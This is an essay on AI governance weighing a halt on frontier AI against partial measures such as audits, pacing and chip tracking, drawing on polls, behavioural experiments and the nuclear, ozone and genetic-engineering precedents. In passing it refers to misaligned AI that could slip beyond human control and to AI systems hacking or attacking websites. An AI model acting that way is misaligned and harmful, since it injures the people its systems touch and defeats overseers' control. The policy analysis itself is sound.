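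Even so, he argues that limited success would be valuable. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building world-ending AI for at least a few years. He expects those early years to be the most useful for safety research, because researchers would make the easiest improvements first. During a delay, about 0.75% of people would still die each year, and he puts the chance of some other existential catastrophe at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he argues that another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks a reduction of that size is quite easy to achieve each year for a few years, though maybe not for decades.

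These assumptions are generous, since they describe a pause with no side effects that governments start and end sensibly. Carlsmith concedes that a real pause could concentrate power, help authoritarian countries catch up, leave an overhang, or cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He worries most about concentrated power. He also accepts that the costs of a pause could come to outweigh its benefits while a serious risk of misalignment remained. He disagrees with people who want to abandon technical safety work and campaign only for a ban.

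One of his objections applies more to Plan A than to a plain halt. An international body that approves new models has to examine how companies build them, and its staff might pass the companies' secrets to a rival. Plan A avoids this by making the research public, but then the leading country has to give up its lead in methods, which its security agencies would strongly oppose. A halt that approves nothing doesn't have this problem until someone wants to end the halt. Slowing and halting therefore need similar monitoring, but slowing also needs a trusted process for approving models.

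### Who would use the off switch

An off switch also needs someone with the authority and the will to use it. In the decision model used earlier, suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will want a halt in time, and a 25% chance that they will then have the means to carry it out. The chance of a halt is 5%. If chip tracking and inspections raised the second figure to 75%, the chance of a halt would be 15%, enough for the model's pessimist to accept even a slightly harmful measure. But no amount of monitoring could raise it above 20% unless it also made governments more willing to act. Carlsmith calls political will the "first and most central bottleneck".

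Governments can be willing to block AI without having clear rules for it. According to ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models in August, using unspecified criteria. This shows that officials will act against a company, but not that they would stop every company or do so because of a danger to humanity. An agency could also have a complete record of every chip but no legal power to turn any of them off.

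A law that sets up chip tracking or inspections could settle in advance which official may order a stop, what evidence that official needs, and who decides when training can resume. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own countries' AI would probably also enforce the rules on other countries. That is plausible, but leaders may not become worried enough in time.

Plan A's kill switches would give each government the power to destroy its rival's new chips, and a government that caught the other side cheating would have strong reason to use that power. The switches would do much less good if both governments wanted to keep building.

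## Whether partial measures build or use up support for a halt

An off switch needs leaders who are willing to use it. Partial measures could make leaders more or less willing, and so could the campaign for a halt. In the earlier decision model, these effects change the chance that a halt follows.

### How a weak law changes the politics

A weak law can set a precedent. Once Congress has told companies to stop training until they fix a problem, a broader stop is a smaller step. Officials also gain experience from enforcing the law, and can later tell a president what inspectors can check. The law also gives some people a stake in regulation, such as evaluators who earn their living from audits. Evaluators would probably lobby for more auditing, but they may not want a halt, because their work depends on companies continuing to build models.

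A partial measure can also make a halt less likely. Voters may feel that the government has dealt with AI and turn to other issues. Companies may accept mild rules in exchange for protection from stronger ones. If a few years pass without a disaster, people may decide that the warnings were exaggerated, even if the measure prevented a disaster.

Protection for companies is the easiest of these to check, because it appears in the text of a bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI pointed out in Common Dreams that the industry draft Anthropic's lobbyists promoted in October would have overridden certain state AI laws. 80,000 Hours (2026) called the companies' bill "counterproductive". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* connects the companies' interest in pacing to the economist George Stigler's argument that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them.

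Campaigners can oppose a clause that overrides state laws and still support the rest of a bill. Bullock doubts that Anthropic will lobby for the rules in Amodei's November essay. To test this, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong federal bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

Recent events give less support to the fear about exaggerated warnings. In 2023 thousands of people asked for a six-month pause, nobody paused, and no catastrophe followed, yet warnings got far more attention in 2026. Miotti recounts that in September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that those developing superintelligence think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Shapira that her volunteers visited Congress about four days later, and that the change in how offices received them was "wild". Elmore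 has an obvious reason to see progress. Still, warning early doesn't seem to have ruined anyone's credibility once something like what they warned about happened.

### Whether a mild policy satisfies the public

In 2019, a team of behavioural scientists used climate policy to test the worry about satisfied voters. In six experiments, they asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could also choose a "nudge", a mild policy that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. The table gives the share who supported the tax in five of the experiments.

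| Participants compared | What differed | Tax without the nudge, or before it | Tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Whether the nudge was available | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online | The same | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online | The same, with the tax's costs spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online | The same, costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online | Whether a nudge about pensions was available | 44% | 44% |
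| 409 online | Which policy people decided on first | 61% | 43% |
| 321 public policy graduates | Which policy people decided on first | 76% | 59% |

The drops in the second and third rows are small enough that they could be chance. Across all the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but not trivial. Deciding on the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge. The pension nudge had no effect, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

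In the last experiment, support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers told people that the nudge would do little about total emissions, support for the tax went back up to 72%, and about four in five people still wanted the nudge.

In AI policy, audits would correspond to the nudge and a halt to the carbon tax. Participants made hypothetical choices within minutes, so the experiments couldn't measure the effect of events after a law passes, such as an audit uncovering a scandal. The carbon tax would also have raised participants' own bills, whereas the first costs of a halt would fall mostly on companies and their investors. Voters may therefore have less reason to prefer audits to a halt. The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI better than its size does.

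To see what would be at stake, suppose, very crudely, that the chance of a halt is proportional to public support for one. The largest drop in the table, from 45% to 26%, would then cut a 5% chance of a halt to about 2.9%. In the earlier model, the pessimist should accept a law that raises the chance of a good future from 0.10 to 0.12 if the chance of a halt stays above about 2.2%, as it would here. If the law raised the chance of a good future only to 0.105, the chance of a halt would have to stay above 4.3%, so the pessimist should refuse. The risk that a law will satisfy the public is therefore a better reason to reject a law that does almost nothing than to reject a useful one.

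### Whether a radical demand helps moderates

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its "radical flank". This flank might help moderates by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them through guilt by association.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants read about one activist group, whose demands and tactics varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same. In the climate experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table gives the average support for the moderate group on a 100-point scale.

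| What the other group demanded | It marched peacefully | It used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End all use of fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, a small effect. Radical demands made no reliable difference in either.

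The result about demands is the most relevant to AI, because MIRI and PauseAI US want something radical but pursue it with draft treaties, marches and visits to Congress. The closest comparison is the column for peaceful groups, where the difference between 68.4 and 70.2 could easily be due to chance. This suggests that asking peacefully for a halt does little to help or discredit moderates. That counts against campaigners who hope to make audits look like the sensible compromise, and equally against critics who think the campaigners are damaging the debate. The evidence is weaker for legislators, who have donors and opponents to think about.

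The results also give halt campaigners no reason to turn to violence. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99. In the AI case, that group would be the one asking for a halt. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, by Willer, Feinberg and a colleague, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

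Simpson and his colleagues warn that their design may favour the comparison effect, because participants read about one group straight after the other. Their experiments also had no opponents trying to link the two groups. Later work gives mixed support. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read made-up newspaper articles about protests. A radical flank raised support for moderates in a British experiment on university catering (485 participants), but in an American experiment on fracking (455 participants), the effect was instead to lower support for the radicals.

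Other researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway for a week in 2022. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The finding is more relevant to politics because the protest was real, but the researchers couldn't randomly choose who heard about it.

### Whether any moderates share the aim

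In March, Leicht argued that the radical flank effect couldn't work for AI, because it needs a moderate wing that wants roughly the same thing by gentler means. The moderates he saw were calling the data-centre moratorium "idiocy" and "China First", and he thought Senator Slotkin's AI proposal was about a different subject. He expected other moderates to condemn the pause because that would be an easy way to show they weren't against growth or technology.

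He also thought that moderates who borrowed from the movement against AI would probably take up the popular complaint about jobs and leave out the danger of catastrophe. Climate activists have less of this problem, because almost any cut in emissions helps their cause.

Leicht's description of Congress was reasonable at the time, but a moderate wing has since appeared. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures, asked for tools to slow AI development because AI might advance beyond human control. When Amodei called for slower progress in a September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The heads of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay within 48 hours, The New Indian Express reports. The signatories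 and executives share much of the halt campaigners' fear but propose gentler means, a combination Leicht thought was missing.

The Associated Press reported that two possible presidential candidates, Governors Wes Moore and Gavin Newsom, announced milder measures in the days before Sanders and Casar introduced their ban. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the ban itself. Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) lists the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, several mainstream Democrats, Sanders and Steve Bannon among the scheduled speakers at the Future of Life Institute's assembly in Washington that month. Speaking at an event doesn't commit anyone to a ban, but the speakers are a broader group than the alliance of populists Leicht described.

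It is much harder to show that the halt campaign created this moderate wing. Amodei said he changed his mind because of faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, neither of which campaigners caused. The governors may have been thinking mainly about the 2028 election.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praises the employees' statement for separating "pacing" from a pause, slowdown or shutdown, so that people could sign without agreeing that the time to act had come. A well-known radical demand may have made that easier by giving moderates a position to distinguish themselves from. Leicht had predicted that moderates would distance themselves from the pause, but these moderates kept the concern about losing control. Guilt by association usually starts when opponents ignore this kind of distinction, as thezvi says many did.

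Shapira thought a radical demand might also help by putting campaigners in touch with congressional offices before those offices wanted advice on partial measures. He and a PauseAI US volunteer had calls with senior congressional staff, who at first told them that a treaty was out of the question. A couple of weeks later, after Coxon's resignation, staff were asking them how much money the government's AI testing body should get.

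Leicht's prediction about diluted ideas has been more accurate for data centres. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in November and that some 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. These votes might slow construction, but they are very weak evidence about support for a halt.

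### How halt advocates received pacing

Most of the halt advocates who responded to Amodei's November proposal called it insufficient, not harmful. Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Sanders said a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thought the proposed waiting periods would still let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

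None of them claimed that the proposal would make a halt less likely. Casar had told the Pro-Human Assembly that adopting guardrails at home was the best way to show other countries that America was serious about an international agreement, though he presumably had stricter rules in mind than Amodei's.

Miotti was harsher about the companies' September calls for pacing. He wrote that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", and his organisation, ControlAI, has given congressional offices in both parties a draft ban as an alternative. His claim is too strong, because a delay could give governments time to negotiate the ban he wants and researchers time to make progress on safety. He would be right if nobody used the time, which campaigners can reasonably worry about.

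Elmore's objection is mainly about order. She told Shapira that a pause "should precede any next step", because people shouldn't make a problem worse while they are still working out a plan. On that view, society could choose audits and waiting periods during the pause, but it would be a mistake to keep building more powerful systems while adopting them.

Lifland wants a pause but still supports most of the partial measures on offer. He backs the risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators in Amodei's essay, which he calls a step in the right direction. But he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as America's lead allowed.

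Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, make the clearest claim that partial measures do harm. They fear "safety-washing", in which official approval makes dangerous work look acceptable. Lifland shares their doubts about approving models one at a time, but still supports a government power to block models.

Whether approval does harm probably depends on what people think it means. In the climate experiments, support for the tax recovered once people learned how little the nudge would do. An agency could similarly say, whenever it approves a model, that its tests can't rule out a loss of control. Companies would dislike this warning and would probably advertise the approval without it.

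### What the polls measure

Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% say it is advancing too slowly. He adds that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. He doesn't name the pollsters or give the exact questions, so the figures are best treated as approximate.

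They show broad support for slowing AI, but neither measures support for stopping it. Someone who thinks AI is moving too quickly might want audits, a short pause or a halt lasting decades. Someone who would keep safety rules even if they slowed development may not support a halt.

The elections are also an unclear measure of support for a halt. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the vote against the Republicans. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to the result by calling for a pause on advanced AI, federal regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes points out that these are separate demands, and a voter could easily support only one.

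A better poll would ask the same people about audits, a two-year pause and an international halt with no fixed end date, and would describe the drawbacks of each. Asking half of them about audits first would directly test whether the effect found in climate policy also occurs in AI policy.

### What the new Congress could pass despite a veto

The Democrats' gains make 60 votes in the Senate plausible for an AI bill, but leave them well short of the numbers needed to override a veto. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The ban is therefore very unlikely to become law while he is president unless he or many Republicans change their minds. Wiblin sees four things Congress could do in the meantime:

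- **Pass measures that both parties like.** These include protecting models from Chinese theft, tightening export controls on chips and stopping smugglers. Whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" might also win large majorities.
- **Use bills that a president can hardly veto.** Congress could put money for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into the annual defence bill or a bill that keeps the government open.
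- **Question nominees.** The Senate could delay or reject people whose views on AI are badly out of step with its own.
- **Hold hearings.** Members could make company staff answer under oath about the models they are training, the computing power they use, and any safety tests whose results they chose not to publish.

Several of these measures would help a later halt. Chip controls would preserve some of the means to stop, funding CAISI would train officials, and testimony under oath could make warnings harder to dismiss.

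The measure against theft could set the most useful precedent. Wiblin suggests that companies might have to secure their models before training more powerful ones. That would be a conditional stop on frontier training, adopted for a reason that people who don't fear superintelligence can accept.

The journalist Ezra Klein recommended this kind of approach in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours. He thought "we're going to slow you down" was a weak political position, while requiring companies to achieve something before release was a winnable one. He gave the example of requiring companies to be able to explain how their systems work, which none could have done at the time. A condition that nobody can meet would have much the same effect as a national pause, and opponents would no doubt recognize this. By September 2026 Klein was calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according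 to the links Shapira (2026) published with another interview.

Wiblin doesn't think these four routes are enough. He wants rules that slow the race while AI is around human level, and expects that getting them will take another shock. He thinks the willingness to act could be 10 or 100 times greater after one, and the public might even want Congress to interfere with the companies. Many legislators would know little about AI and would need a simple message. He guesses that better-informed groups would settle on "ban superintelligence" as that message.

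He therefore wants people to draft good legislation now. Legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is available. If the only finished bill required audits, they could pass it and feel that they had acted. MIRI's draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill at least give supporters of a halt an alternative to offer.

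## What earlier partial agreements and moratoria led to

Campaigners who accept a weak law as a step towards a halt are predicting that it will lead to a stronger one. Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies before, often starting with less than advocates wanted, which provides some evidence for judging that prediction. Four well-known cases had very different results: the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a pause in genetic engineering that scientists began in 1974. For each, the useful questions are what advocates first wanted, what they accepted, what followed, and whether the partial step caused it.

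### The treaty that moved nuclear tests underground

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and radioactive fallout contaminated milk and wheat. Campaigners wanted all testing to stop. The American, British and Soviet governments suspended their tests in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

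The suspension was not backed by a treaty and lasted less than three years. All three countries ran last-minute tests before it began, and the 1958 total was 116, more than twice that of any earlier year. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* records 178 tests in 1962, still the most in any year. The pause probably shifted some tests to other years instead of preventing them, much as an overhang can cancel part of the delay from an AI pause.

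The talks on a permanent ban failed over inspections. Underground explosions can look like earthquakes on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to check suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three. New data also mistakenly persuaded American officials that underground tests were much harder to identify than experts had thought. On 5 August 1963 the three governments settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which left underground testing legal.

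The table adds up yearly figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which appear in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. It counts the few underwater tests as atmospheric.

| Tests by all countries | 1945 to 1963 | 1964 to September 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere | 461 | 69 |
| Underground | 141 | 1,377 |
| Total | 602 | 1,446 |

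The three governments that signed in Moscow never tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which stayed out of the treaty, carried out all 69 later atmospheric tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but not the total number of tests, which rose from 546 in the ten years to the end of 1963 to 626 in the next ten.

Kennedy had to promise more underground testing to get the treaty through the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could have blocked it there, and such testing was one of their conditions for supporting it. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. An article in The New York Review of Books calls the result "a bonanza for the military", because engineers used the tests to perfect missiles with several warheads. The historian Richard Rhodes, whom the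 Nuclear Museum quotes, agrees that the treaty did little to limit the arms race, but thinks it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries by making tests much more expensive.

Public concern fell sharply soon afterwards. Boyer (1984) reports in *From Activism to Apathy* that 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

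The treaty wasn't the only reason. The Cuban missile crisis had passed and relations with Moscow were improving. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted and others had turned to opposing the Vietnam War. But the treaty had also dealt with the part of the danger that reached families directly, such as fallout in children's milk. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* says the pressure to halt testing declined once people stopped worrying about fallout. This looks like a real example of the effect that the carbon-tax experiments found in hypothetical choices. An AI law could similarly reduce pressure for a halt if it ended the hacking incidents but left companies free to build stronger systems.

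Governments took another 33 years to agree on a complete ban. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, as the National Academies recount. Talks on a full ban resumed in 1977, but in 1982 the United States refused to continue them, according to NTI's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons Tests in the Atmosphere*. The National Security Archive blames the collapse of détente and opposition within the American government, where the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing. Negotiators did not finish the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty until 1996, after the Cold War had ended and Moscow and Washington had already stopped testing on their own.

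The nuclear test ban treaty still isn't in force. Forty-four named countries have to ratify it, and nine have not, including the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet countries have carried out only ten tests since the treaty opened for signature, six of them by North Korea. This restraint depends heavily on national promises, and in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. In November 2026 a Russian diplomat said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out renewed testing, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026).

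Nuclear testing nearly ended three decades after the 1963 treaty, following the end of the Cold War, and the treaty deserves little credit for that. It may have made a complete ban harder to reach by committing the American military to underground tests. But refusing the treaty probably wouldn't have produced a complete ban in 1963, because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The reduction in fallout was enough to make the treaty worth accepting.

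### The ozone treaty that countries tightened

The Montreal Protocol is a much better precedent for people who want to start small. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. American negotiators had sought eventual cuts of as much as 95%. In September 1987 they accepted a deal that required developed countries to halve their CFC consumption from 1986 levels by 1998, as *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* explains.

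That target lasted less than three years. In London in June 1990, the members agreed to end the use of CFCs completely, by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. They also kept adding chemicals to the list, which had 96 by 2008. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* cites a United Nations estimate that by 2006 the world had stopped using 96% of the substances covered. The EPA expects the ozone layer to recover fully around the middle of this century.

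Several features of the treaty made it easier to tighten:

- **Scientific review.** Members had to reassess the limits at least every four years in the light of new evidence. They could speed up cuts to chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* says they had expected from the start to amend the treaty.
- **Trade measures.** Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. A company therefore couldn't avoid the rules by moving its factory to such a country and exporting the chemicals back.
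- **Help for poorer countries.** Developing countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money from a shared fund. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* says the fund was meant to encourage them to join.
- **Substitutes.** Manufacturers could sell other chemicals for the same uses. Some of the early substitutes, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though less. The London meeting classed them as transitional, and members later restricted them too.

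Here the partial agreement probably did cause much of what followed, since members used the treaty's own procedures to tighten it. But evidence of damage to the ozone layer was also growing, and substitutes for CFCs were improving. Countries might have given up these chemicals without the 1987 agreement, though probably more slowly and with more factories moving abroad.

### How far the nuclear treaty limited the spread of weapons

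Supporters of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, and many wanted to abolish it. They accepted a bargain in which the five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build such weapons and could get help with civilian nuclear technology.

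The writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI treaty similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that the nuclear treaty failed. Five countries had the bomb when it was ratified, and four more have acquired it since. The article argues that American power did far more than the treaty to limit the spread, because allies under American protection had less need for their own weapons.

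Defenders of non-proliferation compare the result with what people had feared. Kennedy said in 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that four countries had them then and nine have them now. Project Syndicate's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* takes the gap between the forecast and the result as evidence that non-proliferation works when governments make it a priority.

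That comparison is weak evidence for the treaty. Kennedy was describing a possibility while arguing for a test ban, and nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the NPT. Brookings' *Will Putin's invasion spur nuclear proliferation?* gives better evidence: South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty; Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory; and Argentina and Brazil ended their programmes. Its claim that the same nine countries have had the bomb for 30 years is less convincing, because North Korea didn't test one until 2006.

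The critics' count is also less damaging than it sounds. The Council for a Livable World points out that Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and that North Korea withdrew. No country has tested its first bomb while a member. This suggests that membership made secret programmes harder, though it may only mean that countries determined to have the bomb stayed out or left.

Governments later strengthened the limits on countries without the bomb. The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons told the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) that the treaty "was just the beginning" and that later agreements and institutions filled its gaps. She gives much of the credit to American influence, so she and the Free Beacon agree more about the cause than their conclusions suggest.

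Disarmament has gone less well. The world's stock of warheads fell from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, but all five original nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May 2026, the NPT review conference failed for the third time in a row (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). By then, the draft no longer called for the United States and Russia to negotiate a new treaty. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds members still divided over disarmament, the spread of nuclear weapons and civilian uses of nuclear technology.

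The NPT led to stronger rules, mostly for the countries that had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. A similar treaty on AI might let the United States and China keep building frontier systems while they prevented everyone else from doing so. That could reduce misuse and keep the number of competitors small, but it wouldn't bring a halt any closer unless the two countries also accepted limits on themselves.

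### A pause in genetic engineering that ended on time

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared it might create a dangerous microbe. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues proposed a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an official committee to write safety guidelines, and an international conference, as the entry *Asilomar Conference* describes. They published the proposal in *Science* that July. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

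Berg's group had asked for a temporary pause to assess the hazards, and it lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded rules. That June the organisers published *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which matched the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk and advised against attempting a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded, and it began relaxing them in 1978.

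The pause clearly led to the conference, since the same people had proposed both. It also shows that a pause can end on schedule, which people who fear a permanent stop to AI sometimes doubt. But each later step loosened the restrictions, so this case doesn't support campaigners' hope that a short pause will grow into a long one.

Biologists also had advantages that AI developers lack. The people who asked for the pause were doing the research themselves, and few companies had money at stake. Biologists could make progress on their main question in a few months because they already knew a good deal about containing microbes. A six-month AI pause might not bring anyone closer to knowing whether an advanced system is safe.

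### Which conditions AI meets

The table compares the three treaties on five conditions that seem to help countries strengthen a partial agreement, and adds a judgement for AI. It leaves out the genetic engineering pause, which nobody tried to turn into a stricter ban.

| Condition | Ozone treaty | 1963 test ban | NPT | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members can check on each other | Yes | In the air, but not reliably underground | Mostly | Partly; chips are easier to track than research |
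| One country can't block stricter rules | Yes | No | No | Yes for a national agency, no under MIRI's draft treaty |
| Staying outside is costly | Yes | No | Often | Possibly, through the supply of chips |
| People have a harmless substitute | Mostly | No; underground tests kept the arms race going | Partly | Yes for many customers, no for rival armies |
| The danger stays visible after the first step | Yes | No | Partly | Doubtful |

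Four cases can't prove that these conditions matter. All four are famous, and many small agreements that led nowhere have probably been forgotten. Two of them involve the same weapons and the same rival powers, so they aren't independent. Anyone who already knows how the treaties turned out can find conditions that fit. There are also more conditions than cases, so nobody can tell which conditions made the difference. The list of conditions is more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed AI law than for predicting its outcome.

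The closest AI equivalent to the 1963 treaty would be a law that covered only public releases. Outsiders can see a release, just as they could detect an atmospheric test. But a company can privately train a model and use it for research, so a ban on risky releases might prevent real harm and still let the most dangerous work continue. Amodei's November proposal avoids part of this problem because it also covers training and internal use.

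Trade measures encouraged countries to join the ozone treaty, and restricting the supply of advanced chips could do the same for an AI agreement. A small country that couldn't buy those chips would have a strong reason to join, but the threat would work less well on China.

Stricter rules would be easier to adopt nationally than by treaty. A national agency could raise its safety requirements as often as Congress allowed. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States or China could veto any stricter rule, much as a few countries have kept the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty out of force. Deciding by a two-thirds vote would remove that obstacle, but it's hard to imagine either country accepting a treaty that let others outvote it on superintelligence.

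Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer while countries phased out CFCs, so people had a reason to continue after the first agreement. Visible harm from AI may be a less reliable warning. A company could stop its systems from attacking websites without making more capable versions safe, and the public might then lose interest. Regular tests for dangerous capabilities could help if the agency running them had to publish the results, including those for models that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

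AI may also leave too little time to strengthen a partial agreement. The ozone treaty, the fastest success among the three, took nearly three years to go from a target of a 50% cut to a complete phase-out, and the final deadlines for developed countries were several years later. If companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, as Wiblin thinks possible, a partial AI agreement reached today would have to be strengthened much faster.
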